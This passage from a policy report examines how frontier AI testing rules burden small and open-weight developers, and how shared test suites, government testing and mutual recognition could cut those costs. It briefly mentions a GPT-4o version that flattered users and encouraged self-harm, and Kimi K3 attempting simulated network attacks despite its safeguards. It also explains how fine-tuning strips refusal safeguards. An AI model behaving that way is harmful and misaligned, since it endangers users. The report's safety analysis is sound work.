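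Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter of 9 September in which more than 25 organisations, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the President to publish the framework. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. Stan (2026) made the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had still not published the framework the day after the letter, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued for the records.

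Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, and the coalition accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts. But that reason does not apply to the review's structure, its timetable or the participants' duties, which a smaller developer would need to know to plan a release. The secrecy gives incumbents an advantage, but its size is unknown. No smaller developer appears to have said publicly that the secrecy delayed a model or lost it a customer.

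Open-weight models are reportedly exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy, and Gao reports that advisers told the companies the exemption would hold for now. It covers Meta and Nvidia as well as small open-weight developers, so it does not depend on company size. A small company with a capable closed model is worst off, because it gets neither the exemption nor an invitation. The exemption is also odd as a safety measure, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

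It is unclear how voluntary the framework is. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that, according to Gao, forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the result is a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) likewise describes the order as voluntary in form only.

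These interventions are the best evidence that an American developer can face compulsory restrictions without any law on testing. So far they have affected incumbents, which have other products to sell while a model is restricted. A startup with a single model might not survive a few weeks offline. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), a group of senators asked the administration what public process and standards it uses to decide on such restrictions.

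### How the rules could reach exempt firms

A developer below every threshold may still have to test if someone it depends on requires it. For example, a customer might ask for a risk assessment before signing a contract, as Brookings predicted for SB 53. So far there is no public record of a customer demanding a dangerous capability evaluation from an exempt developer.

When the order came out, TechTarget speculated that companies with federal contracts might have to join the White House framework as an unofficial requirement. The order contains no such condition. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring frontier developers to pass a federal review to remain eligible for government contracts, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. OpenAI's blueprint contains a similar idea. Either proposal would make a voluntary test compulsory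 for developers that want to sell to the government, an unusually large customer, but neither is in force.

Insurers could do the same by charging more for untested models. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) thinks independent tests could help insurers assess risk, but doubts that they can price harms with so little historical data. No insurer is known to require a dangerous capability evaluation. Insurers may also refuse to cover risks they can't price, which could be a problem for small developers because they can't pay for their own losses as easily as a company like Google can.

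If a model contributed to a disaster, a court would have to decide whether its developer had been careless. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though most other tugs had none either. A plaintiff could similarly argue that a developer should have run a cheap, widely available biology test whether or not the law required it. A small developer could answer that a $1.9 million human study was out of proportion to the risk. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim about a frontier model.

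The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* shows how legislators could accidentally give exempt firms less legal protection than large developers. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and met some other conditions. But the bill defines a developer as someone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. A smaller company could publish an identical protocol and get no protection. Its models would probably be less dangerous, but if one did cause critical harm, the company would be easier to sue than OpenAI.

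Finally, under the rules themselves, a company that trains a covered model further may become responsible for the result. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model that took 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, or nearly $5 million at the prices above. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission expected few companies to cross the threshold at first. But as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, a startup that builds on someone else's model could reach it without training one from scratch.

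California is more lenient. It counts someone as a frontier developer only if they used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations themselves, so a company that adapts a model does not have to count the original model's computing toward the threshold. No smaller developer is publicly known to have come under either regime by modifying a covered model. Companies that build on large open-weight models are the most likely to be first, because they can change the parameters directly.

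## How testing standards apply to open-weight developers

Anyone can build on an open-weight model because its developer has given up control over who uses it. The companies whose practices shaped most of the testing rules have kept that control, and several steps in their pipelines depend on it.

### Controls that disappear on publication

A closed developer whose model gets a worrying test result can still release it with filters, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 by filtering requests about biology. An open-weight developer cannot rely on filters, because anyone who downloads the model can switch them off.

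*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) examines which steps of a risk-management procedure for frontier models fail once the weights are public. It was written by staff at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the technical substitutes for such steps. The table draws on both papers.

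| Control in a closed pipeline | Once the weights are public | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers | Indirect signs, such as misuse of similar hosted models, modified versions on public sites and incident reports |
| Checking customers and banning accounts | Nobody needs an account | Access for approved users only, before publication |
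| Filtering requests and answers | Users can switch the filters off | Keeping dangerous material out of the training data |
| Staged release | The last stage is permanent | Hosted access first, weights last |
| Later fixes | Users may keep the old version | More testing before release |
| Withdrawal | Copies stay in circulation | A stricter release decision, and help for defenders afterwards |

Most of these substitutes are weaker than the original controls. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

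Staged release works better. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered it more widely through a hosted service, and published the weights last. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, two government testing units published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

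A hosted stage is easy for Moonshot, which already runs apps and sells access. A non-profit that only publishes weights would have to run a hosted service for a few weeks or find a partner with the computers and staff to do it.

### Testing what others might make of a model

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. It sometimes does so by accident, when a business adapts a model for a harmless purpose. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated how much difference this makes. They multiplied a model's accuracy on questions related to weapons and hacking (a) by the share of dangerous requests it complies with (c). The "safety gap" is the increase in this product when the safeguards are gone:

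safety gap = (a × c without safeguards) − (a × c with safeguards)

Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, and complies with 10% of dangerous requests as released and 90% after modification. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives 0.07 before modification and 0.63 after, a gap of 0.56. For a weaker model with the same compliance rates that answers only 30% correctly, the gap would be 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with model size in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Testing only the released version therefore understates the danger most for the most capable models.

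Closed developers already do part of this work when they test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which do not refuse requests. Those tests show what the model already knows, but a skilled team could also train a downloaded model to get better at a dangerous task. Tse and colleagues recommend testing how capable a well-resourced group could make the model. Few people have the computing power to modify the largest models, but one team that does can publish its modified version for anyone to download.

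This also affects which tests are informative. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that every testing method relies on assumptions about the attacker. For instance, a laboratory study with novices provides little information about the risk from a professional team that can retrain a model.

The computing needed to test modified versions of a model is affordable. Testing four of them as well as the original would raise the computing cost in the earlier example from $36,000 to $180,000 per model, less than a tenth of the price of one large human study. The developer would also need engineers to make the modified versions, and their time could cost more than the computing.

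It is hard for open-weight developers to know when they have tested enough modified versions of a model. According to Casper and colleagues, testing every possible modification would take far too much computing power, no standard procedure exists, and a safeguard that withstands one kind of modification can fail against another. A regulator might tell a small laboratory that tested four versions that it should have tested a fifth, a dispute that a large company could avoid by testing twenty.

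Tse and colleagues also want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because more people can misuse them and nobody can monitor them. The lower threshold makes sense if the developer tests the model as released, but applying it to the score of a modified version would partly count the same danger twice.

### What open-weight developers publish

Few open-weight developers have published tests of modified versions of their models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten leading organisations on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Only OpenAI reported testing modified versions before release. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a whole section. None mentioned staged release or training the model to resist tampering.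 The developers may have done more than they reported.

Lack of resources does not explain this record. Seven of the ten developers were Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft and LG, which could all afford the tests. DeepSeek and Z.AI have less money but train large models. Only GSAI-ML, a university group, was clearly a small laboratory.

OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that they did worse than its closed model o3, which it had rated below its "high" risk level. This result helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights. OpenAI already had o3 for comparison and a set of biology tests, but a new laboratory would have to find a comparison model and tests elsewhere.

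Other large companies had published much less about their safety testing by mid-2025. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta reported that it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not give its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a brief section on requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. Meta's omissions are the hardest to excuse because the company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which recommends much more thorough testing in its publications.

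The research firm SemiAnalysis later examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers, both open and closed, released between 2021 and September 2026. The developers included Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 of the models, and for only nine at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and many of the older models were probably too weak to need them. Even so, customers and regulators could rarely have seen any safety results before a release.

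Some laboratories outside the large technology companies publish more. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a research institute's family of six fully open models. Another AI model graded each model's answers to 88 kinds of safety task, for a total of 16,458 answers. The institute also ran 311 tasks in which the model acts as an agent, some with malicious requests or hidden instructions, and compared the results with those of Kimi K3 and other open models. Automatic grading makes this much testing feasible for a small team. But these tests mainly show how the released model behaves, so they cannot replace an assessment of what others could turn it into.

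Better documentation would cost even less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers would report, for example, whether they repeated their safety tests after later training and how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. Benchmark scores are optional, so even a very small laboratory could complete the checklist, but without those scores a regulator would learn little from it about dangerous abilities.

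### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing its weights, and measured the result. It released the model in hosted form in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had unintentionally become better at hacking. The skill came from security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

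It then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released model solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, K3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

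The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the model would have scored 57 points higher than K3, and the removal reduced that gain by less than 10 points. The released model is therefore still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Hacking skills are hard to remove with this method because a model needs many of the same skills to write ordinary software.

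Filtering training data seems to work better for biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which a model that never saw texts about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models that received safety training afterwards. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, so a small laboratory that trains its own models could use it. However, they note that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that a model not trained on a subject can still use a textbook it is given.

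Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company argued that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been available for at least three months. This comparison favors Moonshot because it leaves out the ability of closed-model developers to filter requests and ban attackers.

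The comparison with other open models is more convincing. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered Kimi scored higher but the released K3.1 Pro did not, so the removal may have kept the release from giving attackers much they did not already have. But both Kimi scores are for models as Moonshot trained them, so they do not measure how much hacking skill someone else could restore.

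Few small laboratories could repeat all of this work. Moonshot developed the test and also trained a second version of the model through the affected stages to measure the effect of removing the data. A smaller developer could remove the data without training a second version, but it would not know how much the removal had helped.

### The fairness dispute

Open developers have several complaints about rules designed for closed models. They cannot follow a rule that assumes they can see their users. Such rules also leave out the safety benefits of openness, such as allowing a hospital or software company to inspect a model and repair it for its own use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts, including participants from Meta and from open-source groups such as EleutherAI. The paper argues that safety depends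 at least as much on the whole system around a model as on the model itself. It adds that a lack of standard safety tools particularly burdens people who build on open models, since most closed models come with filters.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if a country limits open models without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to informal channels or foreign providers that are harder to oversee. Countries without large data centres would also depend more on a few American and Chinese companies.

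The argument for the extra duties is that releasing weights is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall published weights, which makes it harder to limit the damage if a model turns out to be dangerous. An open-weight developer therefore has to get its testing right before publication, because it cannot correct a mistake afterwards as a closed developer can. Z.AI, which has a commercial interest in open release, helped write a framework that accepts this reasoning, so the argument does not come only from closed competitors.

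The Code requires developers to test whether any safeguards they rely on withstand jailbreaking and further training. This rule provides a test of both positions because it applies to open and closed models but affects developers differently.

A non-profit whose model is well behind the frontier could show that the model adds little danger even without safeguards. Since it would not be relying on safeguards, a comparison with an older model might be enough. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend only simplified evaluation for open models well below the frontier. The complaint about exclusion is weak in this case.

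If Meta instead had a model with real knowledge of biological weapons, its safeguards would probably fail the check, and Meta could not publish the weights without removing that knowledge. A competitor that keeps its weights closed could release the same model behind filters. The rule has a good reason for treating the two companies differently. Meta's resources would not help, so small and large open-weight developers are in the same position here.

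The complaint is strongest for a small open-weight laboratory near the frontier whose model is probably safe. To show that the model is safe, the laboratory has to test modified versions without knowing how many are enough. A closed startup with a similar model could add a filter and monitor its users. It has to pay for those controls, but it can release its product. An agreed list of modifications to test would reduce the open-weight laboratory's disadvantage without making the rule less strict.

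The critics would be right if a standard required every developer to log requests and ban suspicious accounts. No developer could do this for an open-weight model, so the rule would exclude even harmless ones. Standards bodies can avoid this by specifying a result, such as a limit on how much a model can help an attacker, and letting developers choose how to achieve it.

Gomes also points out that closed developers often let customers train their models further, which can remove safeguards in the same way. A fair standard would require closed developers to test for this too. People who strip safeguards from an open model use so little computing power that they stay far below the EU's threshold for taking over a developer's duties. This leaves the original developer with nearly all the testing. That is hard on a small developer but probably unavoidable, since a regulator could not find everyone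 who modifies a model at home.

A strict rule may also achieve little if similar weights are already public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that reviewers consider which attackers would be delayed by refusing a release, including those who could act only because the weights are easy to download publicly. This would help smaller developers, whose models often resemble earlier ones. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up, so a regulator would have to compare each model with more than just the previous one.

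Governments have not settled the dispute. The White House framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, but the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models that pose systemic risk.

### What outside researchers can add

Once weights are public, researchers can check a developer's claims without asking for access. Dombrowski and colleagues could test Meta's and Alibaba's models with the safeguards removed. Outsiders can do this with Claude only if Anthropic agrees. Open weights also let researchers study the calculations inside a model, repeat one another's experiments and test the model in languages its developer ignored. They don't face redactions like those in METR's review of Anthropic, although a developer that publishes only the weights can keep its training data secret.

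This help is most useful to small laboratories, which cannot pay for many assessors. But outsiders usually test a model after publication, when they can warn users and help improve the next model but cannot undo the release. A developer under the Code has to finish its risk assessment before placing the model on the market, so it cannot leave the testing to volunteers. Hosted access before publication, as with GLM-5.3, gives outsiders a chance to find problems before the model is released.

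Universities and non-profits can examine most open models, but for the largest ones they would need help from a government, a cloud provider or the developer. The toolkit that Dombrowski and colleagues published can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one server with eight high-end chips, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to refrain from suing researchers who test safeguards in good faith, and that some forbid such tests in their licences. A testing standard could require every open-weight developer to make this promise, which would cost a small developer almost nothing.

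## How shared standards can lower costs for new developers

Shared standards could save both open and closed developers money before a release, whereas outside researchers mostly help afterward. For example, if Google and OpenAI help work out how to test a model for biological risks, a startup can use the same tests without paying to develop its own.

### One test suite for ten developers

A test costs the same to write whether one developer uses it or a hundred. Suppose ten developers must each test their models for biological and hacking risks. At the prices already quoted, the suite of tests costs $4 million: $0.4 million for a virology test, $2.9 million for a set of practical biology tasks, and about $0.7 million for ten unpublished software flaws. Each developer also spends about $0.7 million a year on work specific to its own models: two engineers for elicitation and the computing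 for two models.

If ten developers each build their own suite, each pays $4.7 million in the first year, for a total of $47 million. If they build one suite together and coordination raises its cost by 25%, the suite costs $5 million, or $0.5 million each. With $0.7 million in other costs, each developer then pays $1.2 million, for a total of $12 million.

More generally, let B be the cost of a suite, g the extra fraction for coordination, N the number of developers, and e the cost of the work on a developer's own models:

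cost alone = B + e

cost when sharing = (1 + g)B / N + e

Sharing does not reduce e, so in this example no developer can pay less than $0.7 million, however many others join.

Each of the ten developers saves $3.5 million. For a startup with $30 million in revenue, this cuts the cost of testing from about 16% of revenue to 4%, while the saving would be negligible for Google. Fees proportional to revenue would help the startup even more. But the owners of a suite could charge latecomers a high price unless the rules limited it.

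The example assumes that nobody has a suite yet, but incumbents do, so they would save little by building another. A startup would benefit most if incumbents shared their existing suites. A request that they do so appeared in the Code's second draft but not in its final text.

### Inspect and other free tools

The best-known shared tool is Inspect, free software for testing AI models that AISI released in May 2024. *BenchMarker* (2026), which uses Inspect to find flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, describes a test in Inspect as having three parts: a task containing the questions and answers, a solver that attempts the questions, and a scorer that marks the results. A startup can repeat a published test on its own model by keeping the task and the scorer and changing only the solver.

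A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests. They include Cybench, which measures hacking skills, and AgentHarm, which measures how well a model's safeguards work. OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain, credits Inspect's free licence with significantly lowering barriers to entry, but gives no figures.

Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. One was a secure sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code without doing damage. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on frontier risks, used it for agent tests.

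These users are evaluators and researchers. No smaller developer appears to have published how much Inspect saved it, so Apollo's experience is the closest available evidence. If two engineers at $300,000 a year each would have needed three months to build the same features, Apollo saved $150,000.

Tests that are free to use still need funding. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe their first eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals. Volunteers added tests in five-week programmes, each with five to ten engineers and a project manager. Five full-time engineers at the same salary would have cost about $144,000 per programme. AISI funded development and maintenance, and the foundation Open Philanthropy supported volunteer coordination.

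Money also limited the quality checks. To see whether a new test gave the same results as the original, volunteers often ran it on only 10–20% of the questions or spent at most $100. Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in the collection could spread to everyone who uses it. If ten startups and their regulator all use the same faulty biology test, for example, nobody may notice the fault. Abbas and colleagues also warn that relying on one collection could leave important abilities untested.

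A startup also has to explain what its score means. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an audit of 124 tests in Inspect Evals, distinguishes running a test's code from reproducing the conclusion the test is supposed to support. A startup can easily show that its model scored 30% on a biology test, but a regulator cannot use the software to determine whether a model with that score is safe.

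Governments also offer free testing instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from ten government bodies, including those of Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU. It explains to third-party assessors how to choose an existing automated test, run it and find errors in it. The guide does not cover agent tests, red-teaming, assessment by experts, studies with human participants or the interpretation of results. These include the most expensive parts of a dangerous capability evaluation. It also leaves open whether using versions of a test that need less computing power is good practice, although many assessors have little money.

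### Testing by governments

Free government testing would cost a startup even less, because taxpayers would pay for the test writers, experts and secure computers. In May 2026 the American testing unit CAISI, now CAISSI, said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk.

So far this has mostly benefited large developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as the partners in that month's agreements. A basic outside audit costs $450,000, and at that price CAISI's $10 million annual budget would pay for only 22 evaluations.

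Testing the most capable models first makes sense because they are the most likely to be dangerous. A startup far behind the frontier loses little by waiting, as long as no rule or customer requires a government test. But a startup that has just reached the frontier may need a result quickly, and it would compete for the testers' time with companies that have worked with them for years. No government appears to offer dangerous capability evaluations that any small developer can book.

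The EU has something closer to a public service, though for a different purpose. Under the AI Act, national authorities set up regulatory sandboxes where companies can test AI systems under official supervision. Access is normally free for small and medium-sized firms. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes open-source software that assembles a set of tests for each participating company. In an early pilot, the company's system observably improved. One pilot is not enough to show how much money a sandbox saves. Sandboxes also mainly suit companies that build AI products, not those that train frontier models.

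A developer that relies on someone else's tests also has little control over them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint tests by members of the international network. In each, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute translated and annotated test data and wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran a model. In the test of AI agents, automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

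The same study describes one of the few documented cases of a small developer testing a model with borrowed resources. Lelapa AI, a South African company, used free Microsoft cloud credits to train and test its language model InkubaLM on eight chips. None of the five African benchmarking projects in the study reported having secured computing power to test later models. If the shared tests also scored African languages inaccurately, a company like Lelapa would get a less accurate result than a competitor with an English-language model and could not correct the scoring itself.

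### Evidence that passes along the supply chain

Many companies build products on models they did not train. A company that sells hiring software based on an OpenAI model might have to show customers that the model is secure and that the software is fair. If an assessor has already confirmed that the model is secure, the company could reuse that evidence and test only its own software.

The Appia Foundation, founded on 17 June 2026, aims to make such reuse normal by writing specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can check. It belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and has 13 initial members (Linux Foundation, 2026). Three of them, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are large model developers. The others are the chip designer Arm, six industrial and financial companies such as Siemens and Mastercard, the testing firm Nemko,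 the compliance software firm Naaia, and the insurer Armilla AI. Naaia and Armilla are startups, but no smaller developer of frontier models is on the list.

According to the Appia Foundation, all members can join the working groups that write its specifications. Members join at the steering, general or contributor level. Appia also plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, but it does not appear to have announced a cap on industry's share of the seats. The steering committee will decide whether Appia develops its own certification schemes. In another project of Appia's parent organisation, the Joint Development Foundation, general members may join every working group but not the steering committee. If Appia has the same rule, a startup with a general membership could help draft the specifications but not decide whether Appia develops certification schemes.

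Appia has not published its fees. Another Linux Foundation project, the Agentic AI Foundation, charges companies with fewer than 100 employees $5,000 if they already belong to the Linux Foundation and $10,000 if they don't. A company with 400 employees pays $10,000 or $20,000, and the highest membership level costs up to $370,000. At similar prices, a startup in Appia would spend more on an employee's time than on the fee.

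Passing evidence along the supply chain would mainly help companies that build on other firms' models. A startup that trains its own model has no supplier whose evidence could replace its dangerous capability evaluations. It might even lose customers, because a hospital that bought software based on OpenAI's model would get OpenAI's evidence with it, while the startup would first have to pay for its own assessment. A company that modifies an open-weight model could reuse evidence about the original training data, but it would have to test the safeguards again.

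OpenAI also expects Appia to influence frontier testing. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global affairs, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that Appia can help turn emerging frontier practices into open specifications and technical standards. Appia encourages companies to join early so they can influence the criteria. The large developers that joined in June have this advantage over a startup that joins in two years. The startup can read the finished specifications for free, but it may have to buy some of the international standards they refer to.

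Appia has not yet shown that its approach reduces costs. Nemko Digital (2026) published a roadmap under which detailed specifications would appear in August, but there is no public sign that they have. No company appears to have reported any savings from using them. Meeting the specifications would also not prove that a company complies with the law, which each regulator would have to decide for itself.

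### One assessment for several countries

A developer that sells in several countries may have to prove the same thing to several regulators. Other industries reduce this work through mutual recognition. National accreditation bodies check whether laboratories and certifiers are competent. They recognise one another's checks under the agreements of two international associations, ILAC and IAF, so a German buyer, for example, can rely on a test report from an accredited laboratory in Japan. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses membership of these arrangements as one indicator of a country's capacity for cross-border cooperation on AI.

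Suppose three jurisdictions each require an outside audit of both of the startup's models, at $450,000 per audit. The six audits cost $2.7 million. If all three jurisdictions accept the same audit of each model, and the paperwork for each additional jurisdiction costs an assumed $50,000 per model, the startup pays $1.1 million.

| Startup's first-year costs | Own suite, separate audits | Shared suite, separate audits | Shared suite, shared audits | No duty to test |
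|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | $4.0 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0 |
| Work on its own models | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | $0 |
| Outside audits | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | $1.1 million | $0 |
| Total | $7.4 million | $3.9 million | $2.3 million | $0 |
| Share of $30 million in revenue | 25% | 13% | 8% | 0% |

Sharing both the suite and the audits costs the startup $5.1 million less than separate compulsory tests, but $2.3 million more than having no duty to test. Much of the dispute about shared standards arises because defenders compare sharing with separate tests, while critics compare it with no tests.

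Whether a shared standard saves the startup money depends partly on whether the law requires it to test. The American state laws exempt the startup from their main duties, so a shared standard saves it money there only if it would have tested anyway, perhaps because an investor asked. Under the AI Act, a startup whose model poses systemic risk must test, so it would benefit from a shared standard.

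Cheaper tests could also lead to new legal duties. Legislators may be more willing to cover small companies if a test costs $50,000 instead of $5 million, and a court may be more willing to call a developer careless for skipping it. The public might be safer, but a startup that had been exempt would have to pay for the test.

Within the EU, one assessment is already enough because the AI Office supervises frontier models for all member states. Other jurisdictions are a long way from recognizing each other's assessments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments increasingly require tests but mostly do not define what counts as passing. Without such definitions, regulators cannot easily accept a pass from another country.

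Of the 136 provisions in that study, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party; some do both. A startup can therefore send nearly the same self-assessment to several regulators without paying an auditor. Studies of how much a model helps people appear only twice, in the EU's Code and in a 2024 British document, which means few of these governments could currently demand the most expensive type of test.

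OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that national testing institutes use common methods and recognise one another's evidence. American secrecy makes this harder. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy. A European regulator would struggle to recognise a test without knowing its method or threshold. It might also question CAISI's independence, because the unit reports informally to the White House.

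### Reassuring buyers

A recognised test result could help a startup more than an incumbent. Most customers already know Google, but they have little reason to trust an unfamiliar company unless it has a certificate. An affordable certificate might have persuaded some websites to keep the small suppliers they dropped when the GDPR took effect.

Fathom's *The Missing Layer* reports that the lack of shared standards and independent verification already influences companies' decisions about adopting AI. When Appia was founded, Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla AI, said that systems become more insurable if insurers can assess them against shared criteria. Both sources have an interest in these claims, since Fathom campaigns for independent verification and Armilla sells AI insurance. Neither gives an example of a small model developer that won a customer or got cheaper insurance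 because of a test result.

A certificate is valuable to a startup only if it brings in more than it costs. The startup in the table would need enough new business to recover $2.3 million. If customers began to refuse uncertified models, it would have to spend that much just to keep its existing customers.

### What developers cannot easily share

Elicitation has to be tailored to each model. A prompt that gets the best performance from a Google model may work badly on a startup's. To keep comparisons consistent, Abbas and colleagues ran models without any special elicitation, so their results may understate what the models can do.

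*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* used Inspect's built-in agent software and limited each attempt to 75 messages. A startup could afford the same set-up. But AISI found that raising the usual computing limits changes agents' measured ability, so a regulator could object that the startup's model didn't get enough time or computing power to show what it can do. Answering that objection would cost the startup more money for every new model, even if the tests were free.

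The most sensitive tests are also hard to share, because their owners have to keep the questions secret. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to access private test sets, which made it difficult to get results on them for the collection.

One solution is for the owner to run the test and give the developer only a score. In July 2026 NIST introduced a platform that grades models on exclusive data in select areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If NIST or another neutral organisation did this for biological risks, a startup would never need to see the questions. If Google owned the test, the startup would have to let a competitor examine its unreleased model. In either case, a low score could simply reflect poor elicitation, so the startup would also need some help with elicitation.

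Shared tests might gradually reduce the shortage of assessors. A biologist who has learned one test suite can use it to assess ten developers, whereas learning ten different suites would take much longer. But the first assessors to learn the shared suite would probably be those who already work for the largest laboratories.

### Evidence from other industries

No study appears to have measured whether shared AI tests help new developers enter the market. Research on medical devices and exports gives some idea of what to expect.

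In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern studied how long American regulators took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first company to introduce a new type of device waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer than those that followed. The technology's novelty had little to do with the delay, but approval became considerably faster when regulators published objective guidelines. Small firms were less likely to go first, which is consistent with the delay being harder for them to afford.

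With a public guideline, a company can learn which evidence the regulator will accept without trial and error. For an AI startup with only one product, saving several months could be worth more than the test suite. However, the study is about companies that already needed approval, so it does not show that small firms are better off with a guideline than without any approval process.

Chen, Otsuki and Wilson (2006), in *Do Standards Matter for Export Success?*, found less encouraging results in a World Bank survey of 619 firms in 17 developing countries. Foreign testing procedures reduced the share of sales that firms exported by 9%, and standards made firms 7% less likely to export to more than three markets. Differences between countries' standards contributed by making it harder for firms to produce on a large scale. The firms that faced strict procedures may have differed from the others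 in ways the survey did not capture.

Common standards would have spared these exporters the cost of meeting several sets of rules, but they would still have had to pay for the tests.
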